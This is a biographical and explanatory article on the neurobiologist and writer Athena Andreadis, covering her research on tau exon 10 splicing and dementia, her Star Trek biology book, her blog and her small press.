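# Athena Andreadis: molecular neurobiologist, science writer and blogger

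## Who is Athena Andreadis, and how did she train as a biologist?

Athena Andreadis is a Greek-born molecular neurobiologist, writer, editor and former publisher who built her scientific career in Massachusetts. She studied tau, a protein that organises the internal tracks of nerve cells, and how errors in processing the tau gene's RNA copy lead to dementia. Science fiction readers are more likely to know her for *To Seek Out New Life*, a popular book on the biology of Star Trek, or for the small press she ran for ten years. She has also written about artificial intelligence, mostly to argue that minds cannot move into machines. In *Humanity* (2023), a post on her blog Astrogator's Logs, she allowed that truly intelligent AI may emerge at some point, but expected it not to resemble people at all, because "a human brain/mind is nothing like a computer."

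Andreadis criticised transhumanism, mind uploading and the Singularity. Transhumanism is a movement for using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer or another artificial body. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. She was nevertheless a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist roots. Her biography also appears on the *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological threats to human survival.

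In outline, her career runs as follows:

- 1973: leaves Greece for Harvard at 18, on a scholarship.
- 1977: takes her bachelor's degree at Harvard.
- 1984: takes her doctorate in molecular biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).
- 1987: co-writes reviews of alternative splicing, the subject of the rest of her research.
- 1989: opens her own laboratory and begins work on tau.
- 1998: publishes *To Seek Out New Life*, which Kirkus Reviews introduced as the work of "a Harvard biologist".
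- 2006: starts Astrogator's Logs.
- 2013 and 2016: brings out two science fiction anthologies, both listed on the bookseller's author page AbeBooks' *Athena Andreadis*.
- 2015: takes over the press Candlemark & Gleam from its founder, Kate Sullivan, a story she told to Barbra Dillon of the website Fanbase Press.
- 2025: Andreadis hands the press to the novelist Melissa Scott.

### From Greece to Harvard and MIT

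Most published information about her early life comes from Andreadis herself. The short biographies share whole phrases, so they are not independent sources. The author note to *Floating Brains and Invasive Minds*, her Scientific American article, and the one at AbeBooks both use the phrase "lured to the US" for her move at 18, and both mention a scholarship that paid her way at Harvard and then MIT.

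In *Scientists Need Science Fiction To Show Reality*, Andreadis (1998) dated the scholarship to 1973 and gave the college as Harvard/Radcliffe (Radcliffe was the women's college attached to Harvard). At 18 that year, she would have been born around 1955 and spent her adolescence under the Greek military junta, which is consistent with the AbeBooks note. In the same essay she traced her wish to do science to the first book she clearly remembers reading, Jules Verne's *20,000 Leagues under the Sea*. Captain Nemo appealed to her because he was both a scientist and an adventurer, "a swashbuckler in a lab coat".

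Her fields of study are a little less clear. According to a biography last updated in 2005, on the *Who We Are* page of Invitation to ETI (a project addressed to extraterrestrial intelligence), she came to America to study biochemistry and astrophysics. The Lifeboat Foundation biography lists a BA magna cum laude from Harvard in 1977, with no subject given, and a PhD in molecular biology from MIT in 1984. She may have taken astrophysics or just loved it. The Lifeboat biography is the only source for the two degree years, though 1977 is consistent with four years at Harvard from 1973. Andreadis wrote in the Astrogator's Logs post *Of Federal Research Grants and Dancing Bears* that research had been her main occupation since 1980, which would fit the laboratory years of a doctorate.

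### Yeast and leucine

Understanding her research from the early 1980s takes a little biology. A gene is a stretch of DNA. To use it, a cell first copies it letter by letter into RNA, a related molecule. Ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, then read the RNA three letters at a time. Each group of three is a codon, and most codons specify one amino acid, the building block of proteins. The cell can therefore control a gene by making more or less of its RNA.

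Andreadis worked on a case of such control with Paul Schimmel, a biochemist then at MIT. They studied LEU2, a yeast gene for an enzyme that yeast needs to make the amino acid leucine. The enzyme's activity drops sharply when the yeast grows in a medium that already contains leucine. The obvious question was how leucine acts on the gene.

Sequencing showed that a short readable stretch of 23 codons, six of them for leucine, starts 151 letters before the LEU2 gene. It is followed immediately by a sequence whose RNA copy could fold into a hairpin of 14 base pairs, much like the signals that stop RNA-copying enzymes. Bacteria control several amino-acid genes with a similar arrangement. When the amino acid is scarce, the ribosome stalls on the codons for it, the stop hairpin fails to form, and copying continues into the gene. When the amino acid is plentiful, the hairpin forms and copying ends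 early. The similar pattern in yeast suggested a model for how leucine might regulate LEU2.

The next round of work, around 1984, measured the RNA directly. Leucine cut the amount of LEU2 messenger RNA about fivefold. But most of the messages started only some 16 letters before the coding part of the gene, well past the 23 codons and the hairpin. Because these messages lack the leucine-rich stretch, the gene is unlikely to be controlled exactly as in bacteria. The same work gave the enzyme's full sequence of 364 amino acids. A stretch of 13 amino acids closely matched part of the enzyme from a companion gene, LEU1. Both enzymes act on the same small molecule, and the shared stretch may be where they bind it.

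The dates and place fit a doctorate finished at MIT in 1984. Schimmel was probably her supervisor, judging from their shared authorship and the timing, but the title and supervisor of her thesis are unconfirmed.

### One gene, several proteins

After studying how much RNA a cell makes from the LEU2 gene, Andreadis began to investigate what cells do to RNA once they have made it.

Most human genes contain exons, which the cell keeps in the finished RNA message, and introns, which it cuts out. The cell copies the whole gene into RNA, and a large molecular assembly called the spliceosome then removes the introns and joins the exons. In alternative splicing, the cell keeps or skips particular exons, so one gene yields several versions of a protein, called isoforms.

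An invented gene has three exons, A, B and C, of 60, 30 and 90 letters, and B is optional. (This example ignores the codons that mark the start and end of a protein.) If the cell keeps all three exons, the message has 180 letters, or 60 codons, and the protein has 60 amino acids. If the cell skips B, A joins directly to C, so the message has 150 letters and the protein has 50 amino acids. This shorter protein has the same first 20 and last 30 amino acids but lacks the 10 in the middle. If those 10 formed a hook that grips another molecule, the cell could make the protein with or without the hook from the same unaltered gene, and neither version would be defective. The length of B also matters. If B had 31 letters, including it would shift how the letters after it are grouped into threes, so C would be read as different codons in the two messages.

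Whether an exon stays in depends largely on splicing factors, proteins that bind to the RNA or to other splicing factors and make the exon's inclusion more or less likely. The same factor can promote one exon and suppress another. Andreadis (2012) noted in *Tau Splicing and the Intricacies of Dementia* that this makes a factor's role hard to predict, so researchers have to work out each case by experiment.

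Biologists took a while to recognize how common alternative splicing is. Andreadis's Lifeboat Foundation biography gives a figure of 30% of vertebrate genes. *Alternative splicing of exon 10 in the tau gene as a target*, a review of possible treatments, gives an estimate of more than 60% of human genes. By 2012 Andreadis was writing that almost all human genes undergo it, and later sequencing supports her statement.

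Andreadis began working on alternative splicing early. *Alternative Splicing* (Nadal-Ginard, Gallego and Andreadis, 1987) compares the process with DNA rearrangement, another way of getting several proteins from a single gene, which immune cells use to make their antibodies and receptors. Rearrangement permanently changes the cell's DNA, whereas splicing acts on the RNA and leaves the gene unchanged, so the same cell can shift from one isoform to another as it matures. The Lifeboat Foundation also lists a second review by her from this period, with what was then a bold description of alternative splicing as a "ubiquitous mechanism".

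How Andreadis moved from yeast to splicing is mostly guesswork. Bernardo Nadal-Ginard worked on heart muscle, which changes its properties by switching between protein isoforms. *Molecular Basis of Cardiac Performance*, by Nadal-Ginard and Mahdavi, lists Nadal-Ginard at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Children's Hospital and Harvard Medical School in Boston. A postdoctoral position in his laboratory would have been the usual next step for a new MIT graduate who then published with him. But the address is only Nadal-Ginard's, and Andreadis's position between 1984 and 1989 is unconfirmed.

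### Why the brain, and why tau

Andreadis told Dillon that everything she does concerns the question of what humanity will encounter, on Earth or beyond it, and what it will become as a species. That question led her to study brain function, because brains define who people are "individually and collectively". She included the brain's limitations in that definition, saying that they mislead people into "casting parochials as universals". Her examples ranged from the conditions people assume life requires to the way a given culture divides its labour.

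She gave this explanation some three decades after the choice, and it may make the choice sound neater than it was. But her 2005 biography at Invitation to ETI already mentions a long-standing curiosity about the limits of the human body and mind in radically altered environments. Her Lifeboat Foundation biography gives a version closer to her laboratory work, in which genes define the species but "our neuronal synapses", the junctions between nerve cells, "define us as individuals". Building a normal brain takes the coordinated use of many genes, and alternative splicing is one way they are coordinated.

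She picked the tau gene. A nerve cell sends signals down a long fibre called the axon. Microtubules, stiff protein tubes that run along the inside of the axon, hold its shape and serve as tracks for cargo. The tau protein binds to these tubes and organises them. It also helps young nerve cells grow fibres and plays a part in the movement of kinesin, a motor protein that carries cargo along the microtubules. Andreadis divided tau into three regions. The front end makes contact with the cell's outer membrane, the middle acts as a hinge and influences the spacing between microtubules, and the tail end binds to them.

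Splicing alters all three regions. In the adult human brain, the optional exons that matter most are 2, 3 and 10. Exon 3 appears only with exon 2, which reduces the eight possible combinations to six, all of which occur. Across all tissues and optional exons, the gene can produce about 30 isoforms.

Exon 10 is the real counterpart of exon B in the invented gene. The tail of tau binds to microtubules through a series of similar segments, called repeats, and exon 10 encodes one of them. A cell makes 4R tau, with four repeats, when it includes the exon, and 3R tau, with three, when it skips it. The two forms bind to microtubules with different strengths, and a healthy adult human brain contains them in about equal amounts. *Decoding MAPT Exon 10 Mis-Splicing in FTDP-17*, a 2026 review of exon 10 and inherited dementia, reports that tau messages in adult mice always include exon 10, so the mature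 mouse brain has mostly 4R tau.

Andreadis wrote on Astrogator's Logs that, unlike most of her colleagues, she did not work with mouse models, because the part of tau splicing relevant to dementia is regulated in a way peculiar to humans. She thought avoiding them made her grants harder to win, since reviewers treated mouse work as indispensable.

### A small laboratory on soft money

Andreadis wrote on her blog that she started her own laboratory in 1989, and her 2012 review gives the same year as the start of her work on tau. Only the blog describes the conditions she worked under. The laboratory averaged two people. Her institution, which she called poor and did not name, gave her a starting grant of $17,000, when by her estimate the common minimum was a million. Apart from the first two years and a six-month bridge, she lived until mid-2008 entirely on "soft money", meaning that research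 grants paid her salary and it would stop when they did. When a grant lapsed, she halved her own pay to keep her staff a while longer.

Most of the money in American biomedical research comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By Andreadis's figures, the NIH funded 30 to 40% of applications when she began her doctorate and about 7% at the time of the post. She recalled that a reviewer responded to one unexpected result by writing, "If this were true, someone would have discovered it by now." She said other laboratories later confirmed the observation, but that she did not consider herself a neglected genius. This is only her side of the story, told as an applicant during a funding crisis. The acknowledgements in the Andreadis review do confirm that the NIH and the National Science Foundation both supported her tau research. The NIH also once offered her a job as a branch administrator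 on excellent terms, which she turned down to stay in laboratory research.

The author note for her 1998 Star Trek book, reproduced by the bookseller Powell's, lists her as an assistant professor of neurology at Harvard Medical School. Later biographies at the Lifeboat Foundation and IEET list her as an associate professor of cell biology at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, and the Lifeboat one places her at the school's Shriver Center. It is unclear when she moved between the two schools or when she left research, but the AbeBooks note, which can't be older than her 2016 anthology, describes her laboratory work in the past tense.

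## What did her research show about tau and dementia?

Andreadis began working on tau in 1989, and one of her early results was a map of the human tau gene. In *Structure and novel exons of the human tau gene*, Andreadis, Brown and Kosik (1992) reported cloning the gene and finding four optional exons that researchers had seen in tau messenger RNA from rodents and cattle but not from humans. The exons have much the same layout in people, mice and cattle, but the human cortex spliced tau differently, an early sign of the human peculiarity that later kept her from using mouse models. According to *MICROTUBULE-ASSOCIATED PROTEIN TAU; MAPT*, an entry in OMIM, a catalogue of human genes, the paper showed that 11 exons encode the main forms of tau in the human brain.

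Eight of those 11 exons are in every message, and the other three are the optional exons 2, 3 and 10. The six brain isoforms combine three possible front ends with the two repeat counts:

| Front end | Share of tau in the adult brain | Length as 3R tau | Length as 4R tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exon 2 nor exon 3 | about 37% | 352 amino acids | 383 amino acids |
| Exon 2 only | about 54% | 381 amino acids | 412 amino acids |
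| Exons 2 and 3 | about 9% | 410 amino acids | 441 amino acids |

The shares come from *Decoding MAPT Exon 10 Mis-Splicing in FTDP-17*, which also reports that the foetal brain makes only the shortest isoform. Exon 10 is 93 letters long, so including it adds 31 amino acids without changing how the cell reads the letters that follow.

### A disease of proportions

For years, researchers suspected tau less than other possible causes of dementia. The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain tangles of tau that has detached from microtubules and carries too many phosphate groups. But nobody had yet found a tau mutation in a patient, so the tangles could have been a by-product of some other process.

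In 1998, studies of families with FTDP-17, an inherited frontotemporal dementia with parkinsonism, showed that mutations in the tau gene on chromosome 17 cause the disease. It damages the frontal and temporal lobes, impairing empathy, social behaviour, language and judgement. Andreadis and nine others wrote one of that year's papers, *Tau is a candidate gene for chromosome 17 frontotemporal dementia*. Other groups found mutations that cause the disease by altering splicing.

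Some FTDP-17 mutations change the tau protein itself, but many others don't change its amino acids and affect only how often exon 10 is included in the mRNA. *Decoding MAPT Exon 10 Mis-Splicing in FTDP-17* lists 23 mutations in and around exon 10. Of these, 17 increase its inclusion and so raise 4R tau, five decrease it, and one has an unclear effect. Andreadis called this "a subtle form of a dosage disease". The patient makes the normal isoforms in the wrong proportions, and an excess of either leads to dementia.

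She concluded that the ratio has to stay within a narrow window. In *Quantitative prediction of variant effects on alternative splicing in MAPT*, Kumar, Lackey and colleagues (2022) measured tau messages in 2,315 tissue samples from 375 people. The median share of messages that included exon 10 was 54%, close to the expected half. But the medians for different brain tissues differed by up to 25 percentage points, and the pituitary gland had the lowest, at 38%. So the window may be wider than she thought, or each tissue may have its own window.

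How the imbalance kills nerve cells is still unclear. *The Role of Tau in Neurodegenerative Diseases* offers two ideas about excess 4R tau. The excess may fill all the binding sites on the microtubules, leaving the remaining tau free to clump. Or tau may crowd the microtubules so densely that it starts clumping there. Neither idea explains the mutations that raise 3R tau.

The ratio also matters outside FTDP-17. Progressive supranuclear palsy is a tauopathy, a brain disease in which tau forms abnormal clumps. It usually isn't inherited, and its clumps are mostly 4R tau. In Pick's disease, the clumps are 3R tau. Andreadis cited studies in which exon 10 inclusion rises in Alzheimer's disease, but researchers still disagree about whether altered splicing is a cause or a consequence of that disease.

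### One mutation, from RNA to ratio

Many of the splicing mutations lie in the first 20 or so letters of the intron just after exon 10. The 14th letter, called +14, is normally a C, but in one form of FTDP-17 the RNA has a U there instead.

The spliceosome finds the end of an exon using a component called U1, whose RNA pairs with the letters around the boundary. The boundary after exon 10 matches U1 poorly, so U1 binds only some of the time. When it binds, exon 10 stays in and the cell makes 4R tau. Otherwise, the cell joins exon 9 straight to exon 11 and makes 3R tau. The +14 mutation removes an obstacle to U1 binding, so U1 binds far more often. Because the mutation is in the intron, which the cell cuts out, every tau protein still has a normal sequence, but too many are 4R.

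The effect can be large. In *Correction of tau mis-splicing caused by FTDP-17 MAPT mutations*, monkey kidney cells with a shortened tau gene carrying the +14 mutation produced only messages that included exon 10. A patient has one mutant and one normal copy of the gene. If both copies make equal amounts of RNA, and the mutant copy always includes exon 10 while the normal copy includes it half the time, 75% of the messages contain the exon. The ratio of 4R to 3R tau then rises from 1:1 to 3:1. This is an upper limit, since brain cells may not respond as completely as the kidney cells did.

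Much of Andreadis's work was about what the brake consists of. One candidate is a protein that binds to the intron, and the other is a fold in the RNA.

### The search for the proteins

In *Tau exons 2 and 10, which are misregulated in neurodegenerative diseases*, a paper from Andreadis's laboratory, Wang, Wang and colleagues started from the fact that the foetal brain leaves out exons 2 and 10, even though cells include both by default. Something must therefore be keeping them out, so the laboratory looked for repressors as well as activators.

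Researchers usually study exon 10 splicing with a test gene, or minigene, which contains exon 10, parts of the introns on either side and the neighbouring exons. They put it into cultured cells, which copy it into RNA and splice the RNA. The researchers make DNA copies of the spliced messages and sort them by length on a gel. Messages with exon 10 are 93 letters longer and form a separate band, so comparing the two bands gives the ratio of messages with the exon to those without it. Researchers can also change a single letter of the test gene, make the cells overproduce a splicing factor, or use RNA interference to reduce one. To test whether two proteins bind to each other, they pull one out with an antibody and check whether the other comes out with it.

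In *SR protein 9G8 modulates splicing of tau exon 10* (2007), Gao, Wang and colleagues used this approach on 9G8, a splicing factor that strongly inhibits exon 10 inclusion. They found that 9G8 binds directly to the stretch of intron where the mutations cluster. Reducing the cells' own 9G8 increased exon 10 inclusion, and 9G8 could keep the exon out only if position +14 had its normal letter. Together, these results are good evidence that 9G8 normally suppresses exon 10 and that the +14 mutation prevents it from doing so. A later study from another laboratory, *Sirt1 enhances tau exon 10 inclusion and improves spatial memory*, also found that 9G8 suppresses exon 10 in cultured human cells.

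People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21, and many develop dementia early, with tau tangles. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Heterogeneous nuclear ribonucleoprotein E3 modestly activates splicing of tau exon 10*, therefore tested splicing factors whose genes are on that chromosome. One of them, hnRNPE3, modestly increased exon 10 inclusion by interacting with the intron around position +19. This fits the known mutation at +19, which, unlike neighbouring mutations, removes exon 10 almost entirely. The link to Down syndrome is weaker. An extra copy of the hnRNPE3 gene could raise the proportion of 4R tau, but a modest effect in cultured cells does not establish that it causes dementia.

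Wang, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *An SRp75/hnRNPG Complex Interacting with hnRNPE2 Regulates the 5' Splice Site*, described three more proteins that regulate exon 10. SRp75 and hnRNPG inhibit it, and hnRNPE2 activates it. SRp75 binds to the same mutation-prone stretch of intron, and the other two bind to SRp75. The paper suggests that some FTDP-17 mutations raise 4R tau by weakening SRp75's binding to the intron.

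The test genes used in all of these experiments are good for showing that a protein can affect exon 10, but much less useful for showing how much it does so in a human brain. A kidney cell has a different mix of splicing factors from a neuron, and overproducing one factor can create effects that normal amounts would not. The shortened introns may also matter. *Decoding MAPT Exon 10 Mis-Splicing in FTDP-17* describes work in which exon 10 spliced correctly only when exons 10 and 11 were far enough apart.

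In at least one disease, the splicing factors themselves seem to be at fault. In myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited muscle disease that can include dementia, the tau gene is normal, but the disease disturbs the supply of certain splicing factors, and the brain makes less tau containing exons 2 and 10. Andreadis considered tau the only documented gene in which either a mutation in the gene or a change in the splicing factors could upset the isoform ratio and cause neurodegeneration.

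### Is the brake a protein or a fold?

The rival explanation dates from the discovery of the splicing mutations. According to *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, a review of tau mutations, Hutton and colleagues predicted that the RNA at the end of exon 10 folds into a hairpin, and Varani and colleagues later determined its three-dimensional structure. In this model, the hairpin blocks U1 from reaching the exon boundary, and the C at +14 pairs with the G at the start of the intron. A U in its place pairs less tightly, so the hairpin opens more easily and U1 can reach the boundary, which can explain the mutation without 9G8.

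Andreadis preferred what she called the linear theory, in which the intron contains a silencer followed by an enhancer, and proteins that bind to them control a weak exon boundary. In her 2012 review she gave these reasons:

- Every mutation that weakens the hairpin also improves the match with U1, so the hairpin is unnecessary.
- When researchers added a second mutation to restore the hairpin's strength, normal splicing did not return.
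- Different groups proposed different hairpins, and all of them were unstable by the standard rules for estimating RNA folding.
- Nearly all the supporting evidence came from test tubes, and such structures do not form in living cells.

The argument about U1 makes sense for a mutation at +3. It is harder to apply at +14, because U1 usually binds the last three letters of the exon and the first six of the intron. She needs 9G8 to explain the +14 mutation. She mentioned one exception to the test-tube evidence, a 2011 result on an enzyme that unwinds RNA, but thought it proved little because the spliceosome has to unwind RNA anyway.

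Kumar and colleagues then looked for the hairpin in living cells. They treated human breast cancer and nerve tumour cells with dimethyl sulfate, which reacts mainly with unpaired RNA letters, and mapped where it had reacted with unspliced tau RNA. Models based on these data strongly predicted a hairpin at the end of exon 10, but also showed the RNA moving among many shapes. With the +19 mutation, which favours 3R tau, more than 55% of the modelled shapes fell into a group with the exon boundary fully paired. With a mutation at +15, which favours 4R tau, more than half fell into a group where the boundary was easier to open.

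Her claim that the hairpin doesn't form in cells has therefore not held up, at least in these cell lines. Her point about restored hairpins also looks weaker. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict the measured effects of 47 mutations and combinations of mutations. A model based only on folding did well on the double mutations that other researchers had designed to rescue splicing.

But the same work also supports the linear theory. Folding alone accounted for 74% of the variation in exon 10 inclusion, linear signals alone for 51%, and the two together for 89%. The linear model did well on mutations that change an amino acid, where the folding model failed completely. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the two mechanisms matter about equally.

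*Decoding MAPT Exon 10 Mis-Splicing in FTDP-17*, from September 2026, favours the hairpin theory more strongly. It attributes the effects of several intron mutations, including +14, to disruption of the hairpin. It also lists SRp75, under its newer name SRSF4, and hnRNPG as repressors of exon 10, which agrees with her laboratory's results. The findings about proteins have held up better than the case against the hairpin, and they didn't depend on it. Andreadis wrote that the two theories were compatible. A +14 mutation could easily loosen the hairpin and displace 9G8 at the same time.

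### Short tau, saitohin and five predictions

Andreadis wrote in 2012 that she had made two predictions once she knew the tau molecule well enough to guess. One was that mis-splicing of tau would directly cause neurodegeneration. Many laboratories, including hers, confirmed this through research on FTDP-17. She wrote this account long after the result, so it can't show how firmly she held the view beforehand.

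The other prediction concerned exon 6, which the main brain isoforms lack. As *What's in a Gene?* explains, the cell can start this exon at either of two later points. Both shift the grouping of the letters into threes, as the 31-letter exon does in the invented gene. The cell soon reaches a stop signal, so it makes a short tau with the front end but no microtubule-binding domain. Her laboratory showed that at least one of these variants exists as a stable protein. She expected them to restrain some function of normal tau, "in the manner of graphite rods in a nuclear reactor", most likely the growth of nerve fibres. Later work suggested that they affect the transport of cargo along the axon instead. She considered her prediction confirmed, though she had named the wrong function, which seems fair.

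The 2012 review ends with three new predictions. The first was that relaying signals within the cell would prove to be a major function of tau. This was a fairly safe prediction, because *The Many Faces of Tau* (Morris, Maeda and colleagues, 2011) had already reviewed tau's emerging roles in signalling. Research has continued in that direction, although whether signalling is a "major" function is a matter of judgement.

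She also predicted that saitohin, a small gene in the intron between exons 9 and 10 of the tau gene, would be important. Its protein comes in two versions, Q and R, which differ by one amino acid. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas have only R, so Q arose in the human line. Q is unusually common in people with any of several tauopathies. In 2005 her laboratory found that the two versions bind differently to peroxiredoxin 6, an enzyme whose levels rise in Pick's disease. She suspected that Q helps explain why humans are so prone to dementia.

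The idea is attractive but has little support. People inherit the Q version as part of a long block of DNA that includes the tau gene and isn't reshuffled between generations, so any other difference in that block could explain the association with disease. She predicted that Q changes a function of tau, but the binding result doesn't identify one.

Her last prediction was that a way to prevent or cure tauopathies would come from an unexpected finding, "far from the street lamp of the obvious".

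### Treatments in 2026

Andreadis wrote in 2012 that since she had begun working on tau, "we have not come a single step closer toward preventing or curing dementia." She also doubted that drugs aimed at splicing factors would work, because these factors regulate many other genes.

Researchers who want to correct the ratio have mostly targeted the tau RNA. *Correction of tau mis-splicing caused by FTDP-17 MAPT mutations* describes a method in which the cell splices a supplied piece of RNA onto its own tau RNA, producing a message without exon 10. The method restored these messages in cultured cells with the +14 mutation. *RNA Secondary Structure-Based Design of Antisense Peptide Nucleic Acids* covers synthetic strands that target the hairpin, an approach that makes little sense if the hairpin doesn't exist. *Decoding MAPT Exon 10 Mis-Splicing in FTDP-17* still describes splicing correction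 as a potential therapy.

Drugs that lower tau are further along in development. Biogen's diranersen is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that binds to tau RNA and reduces how much tau protein the cell makes. It lowers 3R and 4R tau alike and isn't designed to correct their ratio, so it doesn't build on Andreadis's splicing work. A phase 2 trial, CELIA, tested it in people with early Alzheimer's disease.

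The first full results came out in July 2026. The neurologist Catherine Mummery called them a proof of concept that reducing tau may slow the disease, but analysts were sceptical (Breindl, 2026, *Celia trial*). One reason for caution was that higher doses did no better, and nobody could say why (Bell, 2026, *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*).

Two-year results followed in November. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that people on the 60-milligram dose declined 38% less than those who had started on placebo, up from 26% at week 76. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, which implies that the comparison group declined about 2.9 points and the treated group about 1.8. The treated patients still got worse, and these are interim figures from a mid-stage trial.

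Andreadis had reservations about removing tau. In *Tau gene alternative splicing* (2005), she noted that mice without tau survive but have developmental and cognitive defects. By 2012 some researchers were arguing that people might be better off without the protein in old age. She replied that families with small deletions around the tau gene have learning disabilities, and that this "should give us pause". Diranersen lowers tau in older adults, whose brains have already developed, so those families are an imperfect guide to its risks. Lowering the protein that forms the tangles is a very obvious strategy, which places it under the street lamp. If larger trials confirm the benefit, they will count somewhat against her last prediction, although slowing a disease falls well short of the prevention or cure she had in mind.

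## How did she become a science writer, blogger and publisher?

While her laboratory was working out how cells splice tau, Andreadis was writing a book about Star Trek. Crown published *To Seek Out New Life: The Biology of Star Trek* in April 1998, the same year she co-wrote the paper proposing tau as the gene behind FTDP-17. She didn't yet have tenure, and she told Dillon that the risk horrified her colleagues. She went ahead because she didn't want to wait for retirement, when she might have "too little buckle left to swash".

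Some colleagues assured her that they had never polluted their minds with the show. Others warned her that people would write her off as a "science popularizer". Several of them later came to her quietly to talk about the science in it. In her 1998 account, the warnings concerned her reputation as a serious scientist. In *The Double Helix*, a 2003 reworking of the same essay, she added that they also concerned her chances of tenure. By then she was an associate professor, so the book evidently hadn't stopped her from advancing.

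### The biology of Star Trek

The book starts with whether life could be based on an element other than carbon. It goes on to human-alien hybrids, shape-shifters, androids, immortality, suspended animation and telepathy, and ends with the societies and ethics of the series. Andreadis often took an invented creature and asked which rules it would still have to follow. Kirkus Reviews gives the example of silicon-based organisms, which would still need some kind of genetic code to reproduce and senses to learn about their surroundings.

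She also used biology to criticise the show. According to Techgnosis' *Physicists on Star Trek* (1998), she thought its writers kept imagining humans, because its aliens interbreed easily and few of its life forms are really strange. She compared the Federation, whose crews carry their germs to unknown planets, to "a Texan on holiday". Techgnosis found the book "incisive if somewhat rambling" and much better than two rivals on the biology and brain science of Star Trek.

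Some fans took the criticism personally. In *Book Review*, Klaes defended her against readers who complained that she had missed that Star Trek is fiction. He thought she was making exactly that point. Lawrence Krauss's 1995 bestseller *The Physics of Star Trek* was probably a bigger problem. Zimmerman recalls in *Becoming Alien* that it overshadowed both 1998 books on the show's biology, because people still associated Star Trek with space and engineering.

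In the epilogue, Andreadis sorts the show's technologies by how likely they are. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Look Back at Star Trek's Biology* (2009), she expected cloning, regrown organs and limbs, intelligent robots and immersive virtual reality, but thought immortality, psychic powers, transporters and universal translators unlikely. Cloning was a safe prediction two years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, while regrown human limbs are still a long way off. Software now translates speech between major languages almost instantly, but the Star Trek device also translates languages nobody has met before, which is a much harder problem.

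According to Invitation to ETI, the book brought her invitations to speak at NASA research laboratories, the Mars Society and the NIH, which wanted a talk on the future of medicine. Columbus State University used the book in a biology course and Virginia Tech in a literature course.

### Why science needs science fiction

In her essay *The Double Helix*, Andreadis explained why she had written the book. The essay appeared in a journal of the National Education Association, an American teachers' union, and she told Dillon that it won an education award.

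She complained that she had signed up to be an architect and found herself a bricklayer. She said academic biologists are rewarded for collecting data and treated with suspicion if they speculate even mildly about what the data mean. She suspected that biologists were insecure and wanted to look as tough as physicists. Scientists in each field also guard their territory with jargon, which shuts out the public and makes people reluctant to pay for basic research.

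She argued that science fiction writers can start from any premise, but have to work out its consequences across fields that scientists keep apart. A writer who invents a planet with two suns has to work out its orbit, then how the orbit affects the geology, and then what could live there. A species with five sexes needs a biology and a society that fit together.

She also thought science fiction drew people into science. The residents of her Harvard dormitory fought over the television except when Star Trek was on, and they spent the commercial breaks debating whether its technology could work. She argued that humanity needs a large common goal and will eventually have to leave Earth. Science would build the starships, but "it's science fiction that will make us want to board them." She still stood by that line when she wrote *Science Fiction Goes McDonald's*, a HuffPost piece attacking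 what the genre had become.

The recruitment argument is easier to believe. Zimmerman, a plant biologist, says that *Star Trek: The Next Generation* nudged her towards science, much as Verne did for Andreadis. But both accounts come from people who became scientists, and nobody has asked equally keen fans who didn't. Andreadis's best example of winning over the public was Carl Sagan's *Cosmos*, which she thought had done more for the prestige of science than decades of NIH reports to Congress. *Cosmos* was a documentary, so the example supports explaining science well.

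Star Trek is also an odd example of following a premise through, since Andreadis herself complained that its exciting ideas "briefly appear" and then "sink without a trace". She chose it for its audience. A better example of her method is the course on astrobiology and space medicine that she started around 2003 for medical and graduate students. She built it around a starship voyage lasting many generations, so a question about osteoporosis could lead to one about recycling or genetic engineering.

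### Astrogator's Logs

In 2003 Andreadis was working on a second book. A later author note at StoryBundle lists only the first, along with many magazines and websites that carried her shorter pieces. She published much of her nonfiction on her blog instead. Starship Reckless' *Stories* offers excerpts from her science fiction novel, *Embers*, and its sequels, all unpublished.

She started the blog in 2006 and wrote about science, space exploration, books, films, language, myth and politics, often combining several in one post. A post from December 2020 begins with the Star Wars series *The Mandalorian*, turns to the chain of command in *Star Trek: Discovery* and ends with *Ammonite*, a film about the fossil hunter Mary Anning. She admired the film's acting but thought the love affair left too little room for Anning's work.

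In the early years, she and her readers argued with each other. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel, took up her post *Dreamers of a Better Future, Unite!* in March 2008. The post drew 29 responses, at least 11 of them her own. By late 2015 she was writing less, and she explained in the comments under *Unfurling Solar Sails* on Astrogator's Logs that she found it "increasingly boring to have to revisit old, obvious issues".

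Andreadis posted almost nothing on her blog in 2021 and 2022. When she returned in January 2023, she blamed other tasks and an overhaul of the whole website. She wrote that her readers had "understandably, wandered away" and that she had wondered whether she still had anything worthwhile to say. But she missed the small community around the blog, and Twitter's troubles seemed to be bringing longer writing back into fashion. Two weeks later she posted an essay about ChatGPT.

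It is unclear how regularly she has kept it up since then. In 2024 Andreadis was posting on the social network Bluesky about television, the Hugo Awards for science fiction and her press, and was still directing newcomers to Starship Reckless for her essays.

### A longevity drug and a vaccine

Andreadis thought biologists were too hostile to speculation, but she could be hard on other people's speculation. She usually objected that they had skipped a step.

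In July 2009 news sites announced a "fountain of youth" drug, rapamycin, that extended life by about 10%. Andreadis picked a report at random and found, halfway down, that the study was in mice. In *Of Mice and Men*, a post on Astrogator's Logs, she pointed out that doctors use rapamycin to suppress the immune system after organ transplants. By her figures, a person would need 200 milligrams a day to match the mice's dose, but the maximum for humans was 5. Anyone taking that much would need to live in a sterile environment and would be prone to tumours, she wrote.

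She added that mice metabolise drugs quickly and regulate many genes differently from people, even when the genes are identical. The tau gene, which she studied, is a good example, since adult mice and humans splice its exon 10 differently.

Her dose estimate was probably too high. She seems to have scaled it by body weight alone, despite her own point about fast metabolism. Drug developers usually divide the mouse dose per kilogram by about 12, which would reduce 200 milligrams to roughly 16. That is still three times her maximum, so her objection holds, but less strongly. The tumour warning was also too simple. Suppressing the immune system raises the risk of cancer, but doctors use close relatives of rapamycin to treat some cancers.

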